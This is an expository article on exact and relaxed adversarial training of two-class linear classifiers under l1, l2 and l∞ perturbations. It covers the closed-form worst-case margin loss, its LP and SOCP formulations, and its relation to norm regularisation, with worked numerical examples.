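# Exact and relaxed adversarial training of linear classifiers under l2 perturbations

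## Linear classifiers, perturbations and the meaning of exact, relaxed and tractable

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that small changes to its inputs, chosen to cause errors, do not make its predictions wrong. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the original training examples. Adversarial training assumes that an adversary can shift each training input by a limited amount, and looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss when every shift is the one that increases the loss most. Most research on the method concerns neural networks, where computing this worst shift exactly is usually too slow, so researchers approximate it. For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst shift has a formula, which makes it possible to check an approximation against the exact answer.

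### The classifier, its margin and its losses

A two-class linear classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and predicts the label sign(w·x + b), either +1 or −1. The vector w holds one weight for each number in x, b is a constant offset, and w·x + b is the score. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, a straight line when d is 2.

The margin of an example is its true label y times its score, y(w·x + b), and it is positive when the prediction is right. Dividing the margin by the Euclidean length of w gives the distance to the boundary. The margin itself is not a distance, because doubling w and b doubles it without changing any prediction. For example, with w = (3, 4) and b = −4, the point x = (1, 1) with label +1 has a score and margin of 3 + 4 − 4 = 3. Since w has length 5, the point lies 3/5 = 0.6 from the boundary.

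A loss turns the margin m into a penalty. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one (a margin of exactly zero counts as wrong), so its average is the error rate. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) lists the usual substitutes for the 0-1 loss, including the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)). At a margin of −1, the hinge loss is 2 and the logistic loss is about 1.31. At a margin of 3, the hinge loss is zero, while the logistic loss is about 0.05 and stays above zero at any margin. All of these are margin losses, meaning that they depend only on the margin and never increase as it increases.

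### Norms, balls and the dual norm

The adversary replaces x by x + δ, where the perturbation δ has norm at most ε, the radius. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of δ's entries, the l2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the l∞ norm is its largest absolute entry. Feng and Paudice (2026) note in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that practitioners typically use the l2 or l∞ norm. On an image, an l∞ limit lets the adversary alter every pixel a little, whereas an l2 limit also lets it concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels.

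In the plane, the perturbations with norm at most ε fill a diamond for l1, a disc for l2 and a square for l∞. For the same ε, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc fits inside the square, so the l∞ adversary is the strongest of the three.

The dual norm of w determines how much such an adversary can move the score. It is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1. For w = (3, 4), calculating it takes one line for each norm.

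| Limit on δ | Shape in the plane | Best δ at radius 1 | Largest w·δ | Dual norm of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | diamond | (0, 1) | 4 | l∞ |
| l2 | disc | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | l2 |
| l∞ | square | (1, 1) | 7 | l1 |

Under an l1 constraint, the adversary changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. Under l∞ it changes every coordinate by the maximum allowed amount, and under l2 it moves the input parallel to w. The l2 norm is its own dual, while l1 and l∞ are dual to each other.

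The robust margin is the smallest margin the adversary can force within the radius. For the example point and ε = 0.5, an l2 adversary can lower the score by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which leaves a robust margin of 0.5, so the prediction does not change. An l∞ adversary with the same radius can lower the score by 3.5, which makes the robust margin −0.5.

### The training problem

Given n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a margin loss ℓ, adversarial training solves

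minimise over (w, b):  (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δ) + b)) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The expression after the sum sign is the inner maximum, the largest loss the adversary can cause on one example. The exact objective is the average of the true inner maxima. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi write the same problem without b. A common way to recover b is to give every input an extra coordinate fixed at 1, but an adversary free to perturb that coordinate would attack the offset as well as the data.

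Whether this problem can be solved depends largely on convexity. A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove in *Convex Optimization* that any local minimum of a convex problem is also a global one, so a descent method cannot get stuck at a worse local minimum.

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is a convex problem in w and b whenever the loss is convex in the margin, as the hinge and logistic losses are. For a fixed perturbation δ, the margin is linear in w and b, so the loss is convex in them. The inner maximum is taken over these convex functions, one for each δ in the ball, and a pointwise maximum of convex functions is convex even when there are infinitely many of them. Averaging over the examples preserves convexity. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the ball, so it holds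 for l1, l2, l∞ and every other norm. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) states the result for logistic loss and for squared error in regression, with an arbitrary norm.

Besides convexity, tractable training requires a way to evaluate the inner maximum, and maximizing a convex function over a ball is in general not a convex problem. For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed directly because δ affects the loss only through w·δ. The adversary does best by minimizing the margin, and the smallest margin is the original margin minus ε times the dual norm of w.

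### Tractable problems and hard ones

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it to any required accuracy in time polynomial in its size. Three classes of convex problem come up repeatedly. A linear program (LP) minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. A second-order cone program (SOCP) also allows constraints that keep the Euclidean length of one linear expression no greater than the value of another. A semidefinite program (SDP) allows constraints that a symmetric matrix, whose entries depend linearly on the variables, has no negative eigenvalue. Boyd and Vandenberghe show how to rewrite LPs and SOCPs as SDPs, so each class contains the one before it. Interior-point methods solve all three in polynomial time, but the more general classes usually take more computation.

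The same paper includes a short derivation showing why l2 perturbations lead to SOCPs. Suppose a linear constraint a·z ≤ c must hold for every a within Euclidean distance ε of some centre ā. These infinitely many constraints are equivalent to the single constraint ā·z + ε‖z‖₂ ≤ c, which is a second-order cone constraint. Adversarial training with the hinge loss therefore becomes an SOCP under l2 perturbations, while under l1 or l∞ perturbations it becomes an LP.

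NP-hard problems are at the other end. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found one, and most researchers expect that none exists. Hard and easy problems can look alike. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the example of setting the power of many lamps to light a surface evenly. The problem stays easy if no ten lamps may carry more than half of the total power, but becomes extremely difficult if no more than half of the lamps may be on. The second rule counts how many lamps are on, much as the 0-1 loss counts how many predictions are wrong. Minimising the 0-1 loss is also hard for linear classifiers.

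### Three uses of the word relaxation

When the exact problem is too hard, people solve a relaxed one. "Relaxed" can mean at least three different things, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

**An upper bound on the inner maximum.** This relaxation keeps the loss the same but replaces the worst case with a larger, computable number. One way to get such a number is to let the adversary choose from a larger set of perturbations. In the running example, this set could be the square that encloses the disc of radius 0.5. A corner of the square lies across the decision boundary, with margin −0.5 and hinge loss 1.5, whereas the true worst case in the disc has margin 0.5 and hinge loss 0.5. The relaxation gap is therefore 1, and the relaxed calculation includes an error that no perturbation in the disc can cause. However, if the upper bound is small, the true worst case must be small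 too.

Relaxation is the standard approach for neural networks. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) builds a convex set around everything the network can output under an allowed perturbation by putting linear bounds on each ReLU, the unit that passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The linear description is exact for units whose input is sure to keep one sign, so the slack comes from units whose input may change sign. A tighter bound does not necessarily train a better network. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports that the loosest relaxations have worked best in training and attributes this to their relative smoothness. The gap between two loss values should therefore be distinguished from the gap between the two classifiers that training produces.

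**A convex loss in place of the error count.** People usually care about the robust error, the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong under at least one allowed perturbation. This includes examples it gets wrong without any perturbation, since δ = 0 is always allowed. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) calls the corresponding penalty the robust 0-1 loss and studies which surrogate losses, meaning easier losses minimised in its place, are suitable. The hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so the average worst-case hinge loss is never below the robust error. (The same is true of the logistic loss once it is divided by log 2.) Under the l2 adversary, the example point contributes nothing to the robust error, but its worst-case hinge loss is 0.5.

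The word "exact" can be confusing. Adversarial training with the hinge loss can be exact, meaning that it uses the true inner maximum of that loss, and still be a relaxation of the problem of making few robust errors.

The third approach still counts errors but accepts a weaker guarantee. In *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) look for a linear classifier (a halfspace) whose robust error at the slightly smaller radius (1 − ν)ε is at most α times the best possible robust error at the full radius ε, plus a small slack because the sample is finite. Setting ν = 0 and α = 1 recovers the original problem. Suppose the best linear classifier has a robust error of 4% at radius 0.5. With ν = 0.1 and α = 1.1, the algorithm's classifier is guaranteed a robust error of at most 4.4%, plus the slack, at radius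 0.45, but has no guarantee at radius 0.5.

### Searching for a bad perturbation

The most common approach in practice, unlike any of these, follows the gradient of the loss to look for a damaging perturbation and trains on whatever it finds. Feng and Paudice describe the two standard procedures for l∞. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller such steps and projects the point back into the allowed ball after each one.

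Every point that such a search visits is an allowed perturbation, so the loss it finds can equal the inner maximum but never exceed it. In De Palma's notation, the true worst-case loss is bounded below by the loss at the attacked point and above by the loss computed from a relaxation. Lowering the upper bound also limits the true loss, but the lower bound may fall only because the search has become worse at finding perturbations that raise the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a failed attack may reflect a robust model or a search that missed a better perturbation.

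For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, a gradient search reliably finds the worst-case perturbation, and Ribeiro and colleagues show that a single FGSM step solves the l∞ inner problem exactly. With the hinge loss, the search can fail. At the example point the margin is 3, where the hinge loss is flat and its gradient is zero, so a search that starts there never moves and returns a worst-case loss of 0. The true value under l2 is 0.5. A random start helps only if it lands in the part of the disc where the margin is below 1. That part makes up about 5% of the disc, so twenty random starts would all miss it about a third of the time. Running the search on the score instead of the loss removes the problem, but this requires knowing that the problem exists.

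*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses "adversarial training" for training on the lower bound and "certified training" for training on the upper bound, while work on linear classifiers uses "adversarial training" for the exact min-max problem. Some recent methods for networks blend the two bounds. The resulting loss lies between them and by itself is not guaranteed to bound the worst-case loss from above or below, although De Palma reports better trade-offs between accuracy and provable robustness than from the upper bound alone.

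### Where the norm can matter

With two classes, a linear score and a convex margin loss, the round l2 ball does not make adversarial training harder than the flat-sided l1 and l∞ balls do. The problem is convex under every norm, and the inner maximum has a formula under l1, l2 and l∞. The l2 ball gives an SOCP, whereas the other two give an LP.

Some apparent differences come from how w is scaled. If w has Euclidean length 1, an l2 adversary of radius ε can cause an error exactly when the margin is at most ε (counting ties as errors), so the robust 0-1 loss is the ordinary 0-1 loss with its threshold moved from 0 to ε. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) remarks that this form agrees with the true adversarial loss only for linear classifiers under l2. The restriction to l2 depends on measuring w in the l2 norm. Diakonikolas and colleagues obtain the same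 equivalence for other norms by dividing w by its dual norm.

The choice of norm affects which classifier training produces, even when the problem is easy to solve for every norm. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi analyse data from two Gaussian distributions. They find that when a linear classifier can still separate the classes after perturbation, l2 adversarial training leaves accuracy on clean inputs unchanged, while l1 and l∞ adversarial training reduce it.

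The choice of norm affects tractability only if something else in the problem changes. With more than two classes, δ enters the loss through several score differences, so the argument that relies on it entering through a single number fails. Ribeiro and colleagues leave that case open for their solvers. Kernel machines, which compare an input with the training points through a fixed similarity function, are linear in their parameters but not in the input. A convex loss is still convex in those parameters for any fixed δ, but the search over δ is non-convex, and Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) train on an approximation in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. When the goal is to count errors, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, under a conjecture about the difficulty of approximating satisfiability problems, l∞ is computationally harder than l2, even for their weaker guarantee.

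## The exact worst-case loss of a two-class linear classifier

For a two-class linear classifier with a margin loss, the largest loss an adversary can cause is the ordinary loss at a reduced margin:

max { ℓ(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }  =  ℓ( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗ )

Here ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of w. The right-hand side contains no δ, so evaluating it requires no search for a perturbation. Ribeiro and colleagues credit the classification version of the result to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) and to Yin, Kannan and Bartlett (2019). Support vector machines (SVMs) are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. A robust version of them predates both papers. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) uses the robust SVM from a 2009 paper by Xu and co-authors.

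### Proof of the formula

The margin before the attack is m = y(w·x + b). Adding δ to the input changes the margin to m + y w·δ, because the score is linear in the input.

The loss never increases as the margin grows, so no allowed δ causes a greater loss than one that minimizes the margin. Such a δ exists because the ball is closed and bounded. The largest loss is therefore the loss at the smallest margin.

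We still need the smallest value of y w·δ. The ball contains −δ whenever it contains δ, so this value is the same for both labels and equals minus the largest value of w·δ. That largest value is ‖w‖∗ at radius 1 and grows in proportion to the radius, so it is ε‖w‖∗ at radius ε, and the smallest margin is m − ε‖w‖∗.

Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, prove the step about the loss separately from the step about the norm, which shows where linearity matters. For any classifier with a single score, including a neural network, the worst loss is the loss at the worst score. Finding that score is hard for a neural network, but for a linear classifier it takes one norm calculation.

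### The worst perturbation under each norm

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi obtain the reduction from Hölder's inequality, which bounds w·δ by the norm of δ times the dual norm of w. The bound is exact only if some perturbation attains it, and the following perturbations attain it for the three usual norms.

| Limit on δ | Worst δ | Reduction in margin |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | −yε times the sign of the weight, on one coordinate with the largest absolute weight | ε times the largest absolute weight |
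| l2 | −yε w/‖w‖₂ | ε‖w‖₂ |
| l∞ | −yε times the sign of the weight, on every coordinate | ε‖w‖₁ |

Under l∞, each coordinate can contribute at most ε times its absolute weight, and the perturbation in the table reaches that limit in every coordinate. An l1 adversary can change the coordinates by at most ε in total, so it does best to put the whole change where the absolute weight is largest. Under l2, w·δ is at most the product of the lengths of w and δ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when the two vectors point in the same direction.

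*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) gives the worst-case perturbation for any lp norm with 1 < p < ∞. Coordinate j of the perturbation is proportional to sign(w_j)|w_j|^(q/p), where w_j is the jth weight and 1/p + 1/q = 1. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, which gives the l2 row. As p grows, the exponent falls towards 0 and the coordinates approach equal size, as in the l∞ row. The paper's printed formula for l1 picks the largest weight when it should pick the largest absolute weight. With weights (1, −3), the printed formula changes the first coordinate and moves the score by ε, but changing the second would move it by 3ε.

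For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0, and ε = 0.5, and let the point x = (1, 1) have label +1. The margin before the attack is 1.4, so the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss is 0.22.

| Adversary | Perturbed point | Robust margin | Worst hinge loss | Worst logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| l2 | (0.7, 0.6) | 1.4 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
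| l∞ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.4 − 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.40 |

Substituting the perturbed points into the score gives the same margins. For example, the l2 point has score 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.9. None of the three adversaries can cause a misclassification here, but two can cause a positive hinge loss.

The worst perturbation depends on the label and on w, but not on x, so for a fixed w the adversary moves every positive example by the same vector and every negative example by the opposite vector. This vector changes with w, so training cannot move the two groups once and then fit a classifier to the result. The worst perturbation is not always unique. Under the l1 limit in the example, every allowed perturbation leaves the hinge loss at zero, so all of them are worst cases for that loss.

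When the input has many coordinates, the same ε lowers the margin by very different amounts under different norms. Lecture notes from MIT derive the l∞ shift, ε‖w‖₁, and point out that a small perturbation can have a large effect when w has many entries. For example, if w has 10,000 weights of 0.01 each, its Euclidean length is 1. With ε = 0.01, an l2 adversary then lowers the margin by 0.01, an l∞ adversary by 1, and an l1 adversary by 0.0001. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) compensates by keeping its l2 radius fixed and shrinking its l∞ radius as 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. This keeps the reduction in margin similar as d grows, provided the individual weights are of similar size.

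### Convexity comes free, evaluation does not

The formula gives a second proof that training with a convex margin loss is a convex problem. A norm is convex, so the robust margin is a concave function of w and b, and a nonincreasing convex function of a concave function is convex. This proof requires the loss to be monotone. The earlier argument, that a pointwise maximum of convex functions is convex, works without monotonicity and for any set U of allowed perturbations. U can be finite, disconnected, asymmetric, or different for each training example, and the worst-case loss is still convex in w and b.

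So convexity cannot be what separates easy perturbation sets from hard ones. The actual requirement is being able to compute the maximum. For a margin loss and a closed, bounded set U, the proof above goes through up to its last step and gives

worst loss = ℓ( y(w·x + b) − h(−yw) ),  where h(v) = max { v·δ : δ in U }

The function h is the support function of U. Computing it means maximising a linear function over U, which for most sets is much easier than maximising a general convex function. For a norm ball of radius ε, h(−yw) is ε‖w‖∗ for either label.

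A perturbation set that is not symmetric about zero can affect the two classes differently. Suppose an adversary can delete words from a message but not add any, so each coordinate of δ lies between −0.5 and 0. With w = (0.6, 0.8), the adversary can lower the margin of a positive example by 0.7, the same as under an l∞ constraint of 0.5. The adversary cannot lower the margin of a negative example, because that would require raising the score, and no allowed perturbation raises it.

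Finding the maximising δ also gives a subgradient for training, because a subgradient of the loss at the worst perturbed point is also a subgradient of the worst-case loss. Algorithms for convex problems need little more than values and subgradients, and a theorem on separation oracles makes precise the connection between evaluating an objective and optimising it.

### The hinge problem as a linear or second-order cone program

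For the hinge loss, the exact training problem is

minimise over (w, b):  Σᵢ max { 0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖∗ }

Khim and Loh propose this problem as a training method and conclude that it is tractable because it is convex in w and b. The conclusion is right, but it also depends on the formula having a computable ‖w‖∗. Otherwise the problem would still be convex, but it might be impossible to evaluate in reasonable time.

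They derived the formula while looking for a guarantee on new data. Because it holds for every example, the expected worst-case loss is an ordinary expected loss with a shifted score, so the usual bounds on the gap between training and test loss apply. For losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the margin, the adversary adds at most εM/√n to their bound on that gap, where M is a limit on the dual norm of w. With M = 1, ε = 0.5 and n = 10,000 examples, this adds at most 0.005. Under l∞, M limits the l1 norm of w, which was 100 in the example with 10,000 weights, so the same ε and n would add up to 0.5.

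To turn the hinge problem into a standard program, introduce a variable ξᵢ for the loss on each example and one variable t for the dual norm:

minimise  (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to  yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − εt ≥ 1 − ξᵢ  and  ξᵢ ≥ 0  for every i,  and  ‖w‖∗ ≤ t

The two constraints on ξᵢ keep it at or above the hinge loss, and minimising makes it equal to that loss. The variable t can exceed the dual norm ‖w‖∗, but a larger t makes the margin constraints harder to meet. Lowering t to ‖w‖∗ therefore never makes a solution worse, and the program has the same optimal value as the original problem. (The factor 1/n doesn't affect which classifier is best.) Ribeiro and colleagues use the same variable t for smooth losses such as the logistic. There it moves the kinks of the norm from the objective into a constraint, and they build faster solvers on that form.

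Everything except the last constraint is linear, so the norm decides what kind of program results.

| Adversary | Constraint on w | How to write it | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | largest absolute weight ≤ t | −t ≤ wⱼ ≤ t for every j | LP |
| l∞ | sum of absolute weights ≤ t | −uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every j, and Σⱼ uⱼ ≤ t | LP |
| l2 | Euclidean length of w ≤ t | one second-order cone constraint | SOCP |

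The l∞ version needs d additional variables u, one for each weight. Describing the same set with linear inequalities in w and t alone would take 2ᵈ of them, one for each pattern of signs. The l2 version needs only one cone constraint, regardless of the number of training examples, because the adversary lowers every margin by the same amount.

That remains true when the examples have different radii. *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (2022) gives each training point its own radius rⱼ, so the constraint for that point contains rⱼ times the dual norm of w. The constraints still share one variable t. The paper describes choosing the radius as the main difficulty in practice. Solving the optimisation problem doesn't show whether a radius is suitable, since the problem is equally well defined when the radius is far too large.

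If the perturbation sets differ in shape as well as size, each example needs its own cone constraint instead of a single shared one. An ellipsoid consists of the perturbations δ = Pu with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1, for some matrix P. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the largest value of w·Pu is the Euclidean length of Pᵀw, which depends on the example when each has its own P. *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) presents this step as part of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's approach to robust optimisation. *Anomaly Detection Under Uncertainty Using Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach* (2023) uses a separate cone constraint for each data point in a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around normal data to flag anomalies. The mean and covariance of each uncertain data point determine the centre and shape of its ellipsoid, and a parameter α determines the size through the factor √((1 − α)/α), which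 is 3 at α = 0.1 and about 10 at α = 0.01. The problem remains an SOCP, with one cone per data point.

The variables ξᵢ ensure that the program always has a solution, because setting w = 0, b = 0 and t = 0 satisfies every constraint at a loss of 1 per example, however large ε is. A stricter version sets every ξᵢ to zero, which requires a robust margin of at least 1 on every example. It has a solution only if some linear classifier gets every training example right under every allowed perturbation, which is impossible once the radius is too large. *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs* (2020) uses the range of radii for which the strict problem has a solution to measure how robustly the data can be separated, and solves an SOCP to find a radius guaranteed to be in that range.

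### What happens without each assumption

Squared error, (1 − m)², is not monotone in the margin m, because it penalises margins above 1 as well as below it. In the worked example, an l2 adversary can produce any margin from 0.9 to 1.9. The squared error is 0.01 at a margin of 0.9 and 0.81 at 1.9, so the worst perturbation moves the point further onto the correct side. The formula for margin losses would give 0.01 instead of the correct worst-case loss of 0.81.

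For a convex loss, the worst case is still simple to find, because the reachable margins form an interval and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any norm and any convex loss that satisfies a mild continuity condition, the worst-case loss is the larger of the losses at the score plus ε‖w‖∗ and the score minus ε‖w‖∗. For squared error, this gives (|1 − m| + ε‖w‖∗)², which is (0.4 + 0.5)² = 0.81 in the example. Training remains a convex problem, since its convexity never depended on the loss being monotone.

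Checking the two ends of the interval also finds the worst case for some losses that aren't convex. Khim and Loh treat regression losses that rise on both sides of the correct value and then level off at a cap. They write such a loss as the larger of an increasing function and a decreasing one, which are largest at opposite ends of the interval. A loss that peaks in the middle would require a search along the interval, but that search is one-dimensional regardless of the input's dimension. The reduction to an interval is specific to two classes, because cross-entropy with three or more classes depends on several score differences at once.

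**A nonconvex loss.** The proof of the formula doesn't use convexity of the loss, so the formula also holds for the 0-1 loss, where the worst case is an error exactly when y(w·x + b) ≤ ε‖w‖∗, and for the ramp loss, which is the hinge loss capped at some maximum. The inner maximum is as easy to compute as before, but the outer problem of choosing w and b can be hard, even without an adversary. *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025) describes the original SVM problem as having a parameter η, where η = 0 counts errors and η = 1 gives the hinge loss. The problem is NP-hard for every η below 1, which is why Cortes and Vapnik, who introduced it, recommended η = 1.

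A nonconvex loss can still be useful when the data contain outliers. A mislabelled example with a robust margin of −9 has a hinge loss of 10, but a ramp loss of only 1 if the cap is 1. The same paper notes that such outliers strongly influence where the hinge loss places the boundary, and that convex substitutes perform worse than the 0-1 loss when the data contain them. Computing the inner maximum exactly does not remove this sensitivity to outliers.

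Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, and a perturbation that moves one outside this range does not produce a valid image. The allowed perturbations are then the part of the l2 ball that keeps every pixel within range. This set is convex, and maximising a linear function over it is easy, but the maximum is no longer ε‖w‖₂.

With the same w, b, label and radius, the point x = (1, 0.1) has margin 0.68. The unrestricted worst perturbation is (−0.3, −0.4), which would take the second coordinate to −0.3, but the valid range allows it to fall by only 0.1. The adversary can use the rest of the radius to lower the first coordinate by √(0.25 − 0.01) ≈ 0.49. The three ways of calculating the worst case give different answers here.

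| Calculation | Perturbation | Margin | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, ignoring the range | (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Exact | (−0.49, −0.1) | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Formula's perturbation, clipped to the range | (−0.3, −0.1) | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Ignoring the range gives an upper bound on the true worst-case loss because it lets the adversary use impossible inputs, while clipping gives a lower bound because it leaves part of the radius unused. With more coordinates, the exact solution multiplies −yw by a common factor, clips each coordinate to its range, and increases the factor until the perturbation has length ε or every coordinate that can lower the margin has reached its limit. Finding the factor takes a one-dimensional search. Training with the hinge loss is still an SOCP, but each example now has its own allowed set, so it needs its own cone constraint and about d extra variables.

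Clipping is exact for l∞ because the coordinates don't share a budget. For l1, the adversary uses its budget on the most heavily weighted coordinate until that coordinate reaches the edge of its range, then moves on to the next most heavily weighted one.

Suppose the adversary can change at most k coordinates, each by at most ε. The average of two such perturbations can change up to 2k coordinates, so the set of allowed perturbations is not convex. The worst case is still easy to find, because the margin falls most when the adversary changes the k coordinates with the largest absolute weights by ε each. With weights (3, −2, 1), k = 2 and ε = 0.5, the margin falls by 0.5 × (3 + 2) = 2.5.

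The gaps in the set do not change the worst-case loss, because a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Each point of the hull is a weighted average of points in the set, so the function's value there is the same average of its values at those points and cannot exceed the largest of them. The hull consists of the perturbations whose largest absolute entry is at most ε and whose absolute entries sum to at most kε. Linear inequalities describe the hull, so hinge training is again an LP, with no relaxation gap.

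Some perturbation sets have no convenient convex hull, and maximising a linear function over them is hard. Suppose an input lists d features, each present (1) or absent (0), and the adversary may remove any group of features that contains no forbidden pair, perhaps because removing both would make the input meaningless. If every feature is present, every weight is 1, b = −d and the label is +1, then the margin is 0 and each removal lowers it by 1. The worst hinge loss is therefore 1 plus the size of the largest group without a forbidden pair. Finding that size is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard.

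The worst-case loss is still convex in w and b, but computing its value is NP-hard even at this one choice of w and b. Letting the adversary ignore the forbidden pairs gives an easy upper bound of 1 + d, but the true value is 2 if every pair is forbidden.

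## Worst-case training compared with ordinary norm regularisation

Norm regularisation is an older way to keep a classifier from fitting the accidents of its training set. It adds a multiple of a norm of w to the average loss, so training uses large weights only where they lower the loss by more than they add to the penalty. Exact adversarial training also involves a norm of w, because the adversary lowers every margin by ε‖w‖∗. Writing mᵢ for the margin of example i before the attack, the two objectives are

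regularised:  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(mᵢ) + ε‖w‖∗

exact:  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(mᵢ − ε‖w‖∗)

For the hinge and logistic losses, the regularised objective is never below the exact one. Ordinary regularisation is therefore a relaxation of exact training that replaces the inner maximum with an upper bound.

### The gap between the two objectives

The bound holds because lowering a margin by s raises the hinge or logistic loss by at most s. The adversary lowers each margin by ε‖w‖∗, so the worst-case loss on each example is at most the clean loss plus ε‖w‖∗, and averaging over the examples gives the regularised objective. A loss whose steepest slope is L needs a penalty of Lε‖w‖∗ instead. The squared hinge loss gets steeper without limit as the margin falls, so no fixed multiple of the norm gives such a bound.

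For the hinge loss, the size of the gap depends on where the margin lies.

| Margin m before the attack | Increase in loss under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1 | s | 0 |
| between 1 and 1 + s | 1 + s − m | m − 1 |
| 1 + s or more | 0 | s |

The gap vanishes only if every training example has a margin of at most 1. Well-classified examples, with margins above 1, contribute to the gap because the adversary must reduce their margins to 1 before the hinge loss starts to rise, while the regularised objective always adds the full penalty.

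Take a classifier with ‖w‖∗ = 1, a radius of 0.5, and three examples with margins 0.4, 1.2 and 3.

| Margin | Clean hinge loss | Exact worst-case loss | Clean loss plus penalty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.7 | 0.233 |

The mean logistic loss is 0.275 on clean inputs, 0.409 under the exact worst-case attack and 0.775 with the norm penalty. The gap between the exact and regularised losses is never exactly zero, because the slope of the logistic loss only approaches −1 for very negative margins. Even for the example with margin 0.4, the attack raises the loss by only 0.23, less than half of the 0.5 penalty.

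The gap also changes how strongly training shrinks the weights. With the margins held fixed, a small increase in ‖w‖∗ raises the regularised objective by ε times that increase. It raises the exact hinge objective by that amount times the share of examples whose robust margin is below 1, which is two thirds here. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this comparison for logistic regression under l∞ perturbations, where ‖w‖∗ is the l1 norm. They call the added penalty weight decay and consider it more pessimistic, because it keeps shrinking the weights however confident the predictions are, whereas the penalty inside the loss fades once the margins are large.

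The difference is greatest when some classifier has a positive robust margin on every training example. Multiplying its w and b by a large number then brings the exact loss as close to zero as desired, while the regularised objective grows with the weights and so has a minimum at a finite w. With the logistic loss, the exact objective has no finite minimum at all, but the direction of w still settles down. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that gradient descent converges to the direction of the shortest w, in Euclidean length, that gives every example a robust margin of at least 1. (They list the hinge loss as well, but gradient descent stops as soon as the hinge loss reaches zero, and it need not have found that direction by then.)

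Under l2, the limiting direction of exact training is that of the ordinary hard-margin SVM for every radius at which the data remain separable. The adversary lowers every margin of a unit-length w by ε, so the same classifier has the largest minimum margin with or without the attack. Under l∞, the adversary lowers the margins by ε‖w‖₁, which varies among vectors of the same Euclidean length, so the limiting direction changes with the radius.

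### One budget for the whole sample

Regularisation with the hinge loss is itself exact against a different adversary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an adversary with a single budget c for the whole training set, to divide among the examples as it likes. If no linear classifier separates the training set, then for every w and b

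max { Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) : Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c }  =  Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + c‖w‖∗

The right-hand side is the objective of a norm-regularised SVM, so the two training problems have the same solutions.

Perturbing example i by cᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most cᵢ‖w‖∗. These perturbation sizes sum to at most c, so the total loss increases by at most c‖w‖∗. The adversary can reach this bound by using the whole budget c on one misclassified example, which must exist because no classifier separates the data. Its margin is already below 1, so each unit of margin it loses adds one unit of loss.

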